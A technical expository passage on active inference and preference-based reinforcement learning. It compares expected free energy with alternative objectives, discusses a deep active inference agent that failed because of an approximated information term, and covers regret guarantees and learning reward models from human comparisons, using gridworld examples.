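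A stronger claim is that any agent that minimises free energy must be curious. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley dispute it. The free energy that an agent minimises when it perceives compares its belief *after* an observation with its model. Expected free energy uses the predicted belief *before* the observation. Carrying the first formula into the future unchanged gives what they call the free energy of the future:

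$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\big] = G(\pi) + \text{information gain}$$

where $\tilde p$ is the agent's model with its preferences built in.

With flat preferences, going to cell 6 had a $G$ of 0.41, against 1.10 for staying on the ice. Adding the information gain of 0.69 raises cell 6 to 1.10, so the agent becomes indifferent, like a reward maximiser without reward. Millidge and colleagues usually write the preferences into the probability of observations given states instead. Information gain then counts against an action, so cell 6 has an FEF of 1.79 and the agent would stay on the ice. They conclude that expected free energy includes curiosity "by construction", because subtracting information gain from the FEF gives its formula.

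They propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the whole predicted future is from the preferred one. It has a cleaner derivation and keeps the information gain, but it also favours states whose observations are unpredictable, which brings back the noisy-TV problem. Suppose an agent has no preference among digits and sees a constant 0 everywhere except in cell 7, where a screen shows random digits. Under expected free energy, the agent is indifferent to the screen. Under the replacement, being at the screen always scores 2.30 nats better than being elsewhere, however long the agent lives.

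Other researchers have replied by changing the agent's model and keeping the objective. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* adds "epistemic priors" to the model. One raises the probability of actions whose results are uncertain, and another lowers the probability of states with ambiguous observations. The paper proves that, with these priors, ordinary variational free energy equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's beliefs move from the original model. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the proof gives no procedure for finding the minimum, and develops one. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the result to agents that are still learning three sets of model parameters.

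This answers the objection that perception and planning need two separate principles. It doesn't show that free energy alone makes an agent curious, because the designer chooses the epistemic priors to produce that term. Derivations from other starting points reach different objectives. Without the usual approximations, *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* derives an objective that is the divergence between predicted and preferred states, apart from an entropy term for observations. In *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), Akgül and colleagues derive an objective that has the agent learn the transitions, seek preferred states and keep its actions varied, but has no term for information gain. They add that active inference has so far brought no major practical gains to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning.

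### The agent that kept moving down

A practical failure shows how much depends on the exact formula. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues built agents from neural networks and had them drag a shape across an image. The agent receives its reward when the shape crosses the bottom edge. The reward is highest in the correct corner, zero in the middle and negative towards the wrong corner. An agent that hasn't crossed the edge after 50 actions gets −1.

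An agent that maximised reward solved the task. An otherwise identical agent with an information term learned to choose "down" almost every time. Champion and colleagues also trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added the information term. Even at 1% of its full strength, the term sharply reduced the reward they collected.

The cause was the way the program approximated information gain. This term should have made the agent curious, but it gave the agent a reason to avoid surprises, because it penalised the distance between the state the agent had predicted and the state it inferred from the next image. An agent can keep this distance small by repeating one action until it predicts the results perfectly. "Down" was the best action to repeat, because it brings an average reward of zero, while repeating any other action leads to −1.

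Defenders can fairly reply that this is a fault in the approximation. Information gain that follows from Bayes' rule is never negative on average, and the agent on the lake didn't have this problem. Champion and colleagues' calculations partly support this reply, since the term worked properly when its probabilities were consistent with each other but not when the prior and the predicted state disagreed. But they took the formula from the deep active inference literature, where it is common, and they consider the right formula for such agents an open question.

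Stronger preferences also rescued the agent. The table gives the performance of agents with a larger network for predicting long-term values, on a scale where 1 is the best result:

| Weight on reward | Reward only | With the information term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The two agents converge because the information term becomes negligible, as it does in the proof of Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues.

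### What curiosity costs and what it buys

Even a correct information term can shrink too soon. In the slippery move example, the agent's uncertainty about the success rate fell to a third of its earlier value between 10 and 100 tries, but the information another try offered fell to about an eighth. An agent that explores only for information may therefore stop trying an action while its estimate of that action's value could still be wrong.

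Kandemir and Çelikok prove that in some environments with a fixed reward, an agent that adds information gain to its reward, with any fixed weight, has a constant chance of abandoning the best action for good. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start, therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Taking the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, slows its decay to the right rate, and regret then grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

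*Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) gives a guarantee that also depends on the weight. Its proof assumes that, at every step, some option's weighted information gain is at least as large as its expected loss. The option the agent picks then has an expected loss no larger than its weighted information gain, so the amount there is to learn limits the agent's losses.

Kandemir and Çelikok compared the corrected agent with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm that plans with optimistic estimates from the same kind of posterior. For a fixed reward, the corrected agent has no advantage, and its guarantee is weaker by a factor that depends on how many next states are possible. The corrected agent does better if an adversary studies the agent's data and then chooses a new reward for each episode. Bayes-UCBVI's regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes, while the corrected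 agent's regret still grows with the square root of that number.

The reason is the same as on the windy lake, where somebody picked the rewarding cells after seeing the data. Bayes-UCBVI protects its estimate of one value, while information gain about the transitions protects the estimates for all of them because it doesn't refer to any reward. This helps an agent that doesn't yet know its goal, or that sets its own goals from experience. But it isn't unique to active inference, since reinforcement learning algorithms can get similar protection from confidence sets that cover all the transition probabilities at once. Researchers had already used these sets against changing rewards.

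Curiosity about the wrong thing can still lead an agent to make worse choices. In another example, an agent that also learns what each state looks like prefers a worse action because that action leads to many different observations. If there are more than about twice as many states as episodes, the agent never stops preferring that action.

### Preferences from human comparisons

Preferences can also be a person's answers to the question of which of two episodes is better. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the person prefers episode $A$ to episode $B$ with probability

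$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

where $R(A)$ is the total reward of episode $A$. This is the conversion from reward to preferences again, with only two outcomes. If the totals are equal, the person chooses each episode half the time. A difference of $\ln 3$, or 1.10, gives a probability of 75%, and twice that difference gives 90%.

The agent never sees the person's reward function, so the designer trains a model of it:

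1. The agent collects episodes, and a person compares pairs of them.
2. The reward model, usually a neural network, assigns a reward to every step. The sums for the two episodes give a predicted probability for each answer.
3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's actual answers more probable.
4. A reinforcement learning agent maximises the learned reward, and its new episodes can go back to the person.

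On the lake, the model might start with a reward of zero for both cell 6 and cell 8. It then predicts that the person is equally likely to choose an episode that ends at the Frisbee in cell 6 or one that ends in the hole in cell 8. If the person chooses the Frisbee, one training step with a learning rate of 1 changes the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted probability of that choice rises to 73%. If the person chooses the Frisbee in three out of four comparisons, the gap between the two rewards settles at $\ln 3$.

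An agent of this kind ends up maximising a reward, whatever form its instructions took. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a 2023 proof by Wang and colleagues that, under suitable conditions, learning from comparisons reduces to standard reinforcement learning. It also notes that more than one reward function can explain the same feedback. For instance, if all the compared episodes have the same length, adding 1 to the reward for every move doesn't change any predicted answer, but it can change the agent's goal on the lake.

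The two-answer model also does not distinguish a person who finds two episodes equally good from one who cannot compare them, since both may answer at random. For problems with several objectives, the same paper studies feedback with four possible answers, but that model is harder to fit because training can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

### Exploring before anyone compares

An agent can gather its data before anybody has compared anything. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) collect exploratory episodes before they ask for human feedback, choosing the episodes so that later comparisons will identify the hidden reward. This goes a step beyond the reward-free exploration of Jin and colleagues, where somebody eventually states the reward function. The episodes must not only cover the lake but also differ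 in useful ways. If two episodes visit the same cells equally often, their undiscounted totals are equal under any reward for cells, so comparing them reveals nothing about the reward. Zhan and colleagues also study a variant in which people compare single actions.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose the questions during learning. Their agent explores with randomised estimates of the reward, which takes less computation than optimistic planning. It then uses optimal experimental design to pick a batch of informative pairs, so several people can answer at once. They prove bounds on its regret and on the quality of its final policy. In their experiments, it needed few questions to perform competitively with agents that saw the true reward. Optimal experimental design is a theory of which observations are most informative,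 and supporters of active inference say that expected free energy draws on it too.

According to *UBP2* (2026), earlier work started with stored transitions, human demonstrations or a model of the environment trained in advance. The paper's method starts with none of these and learns both the transitions and the reward while it acts, guided by its uncertainty.

If a person judges every comparison a tie, this agent has no goal either, because training the model towards even odds gives all the compared episodes the same total reward. But the comparisons must include episodes of different lengths. If every episode had three moves, the ties would fit a reward of −1 per move as well as they fit a reward of zero.

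The outcome is different if the person has to choose. *PB$^2$* (2025) simulates a person who answers at random when two episodes have nearly equal reward. Suppose a real person does the same in ten comparisons between the Frisbee and the hole. The answers would split evenly only about 25% of the time. If seven of the ten favoured the hole, the model would learn that the hole is better by 0.85, and an agent that maximised the learned reward would walk into the hole in every episode.
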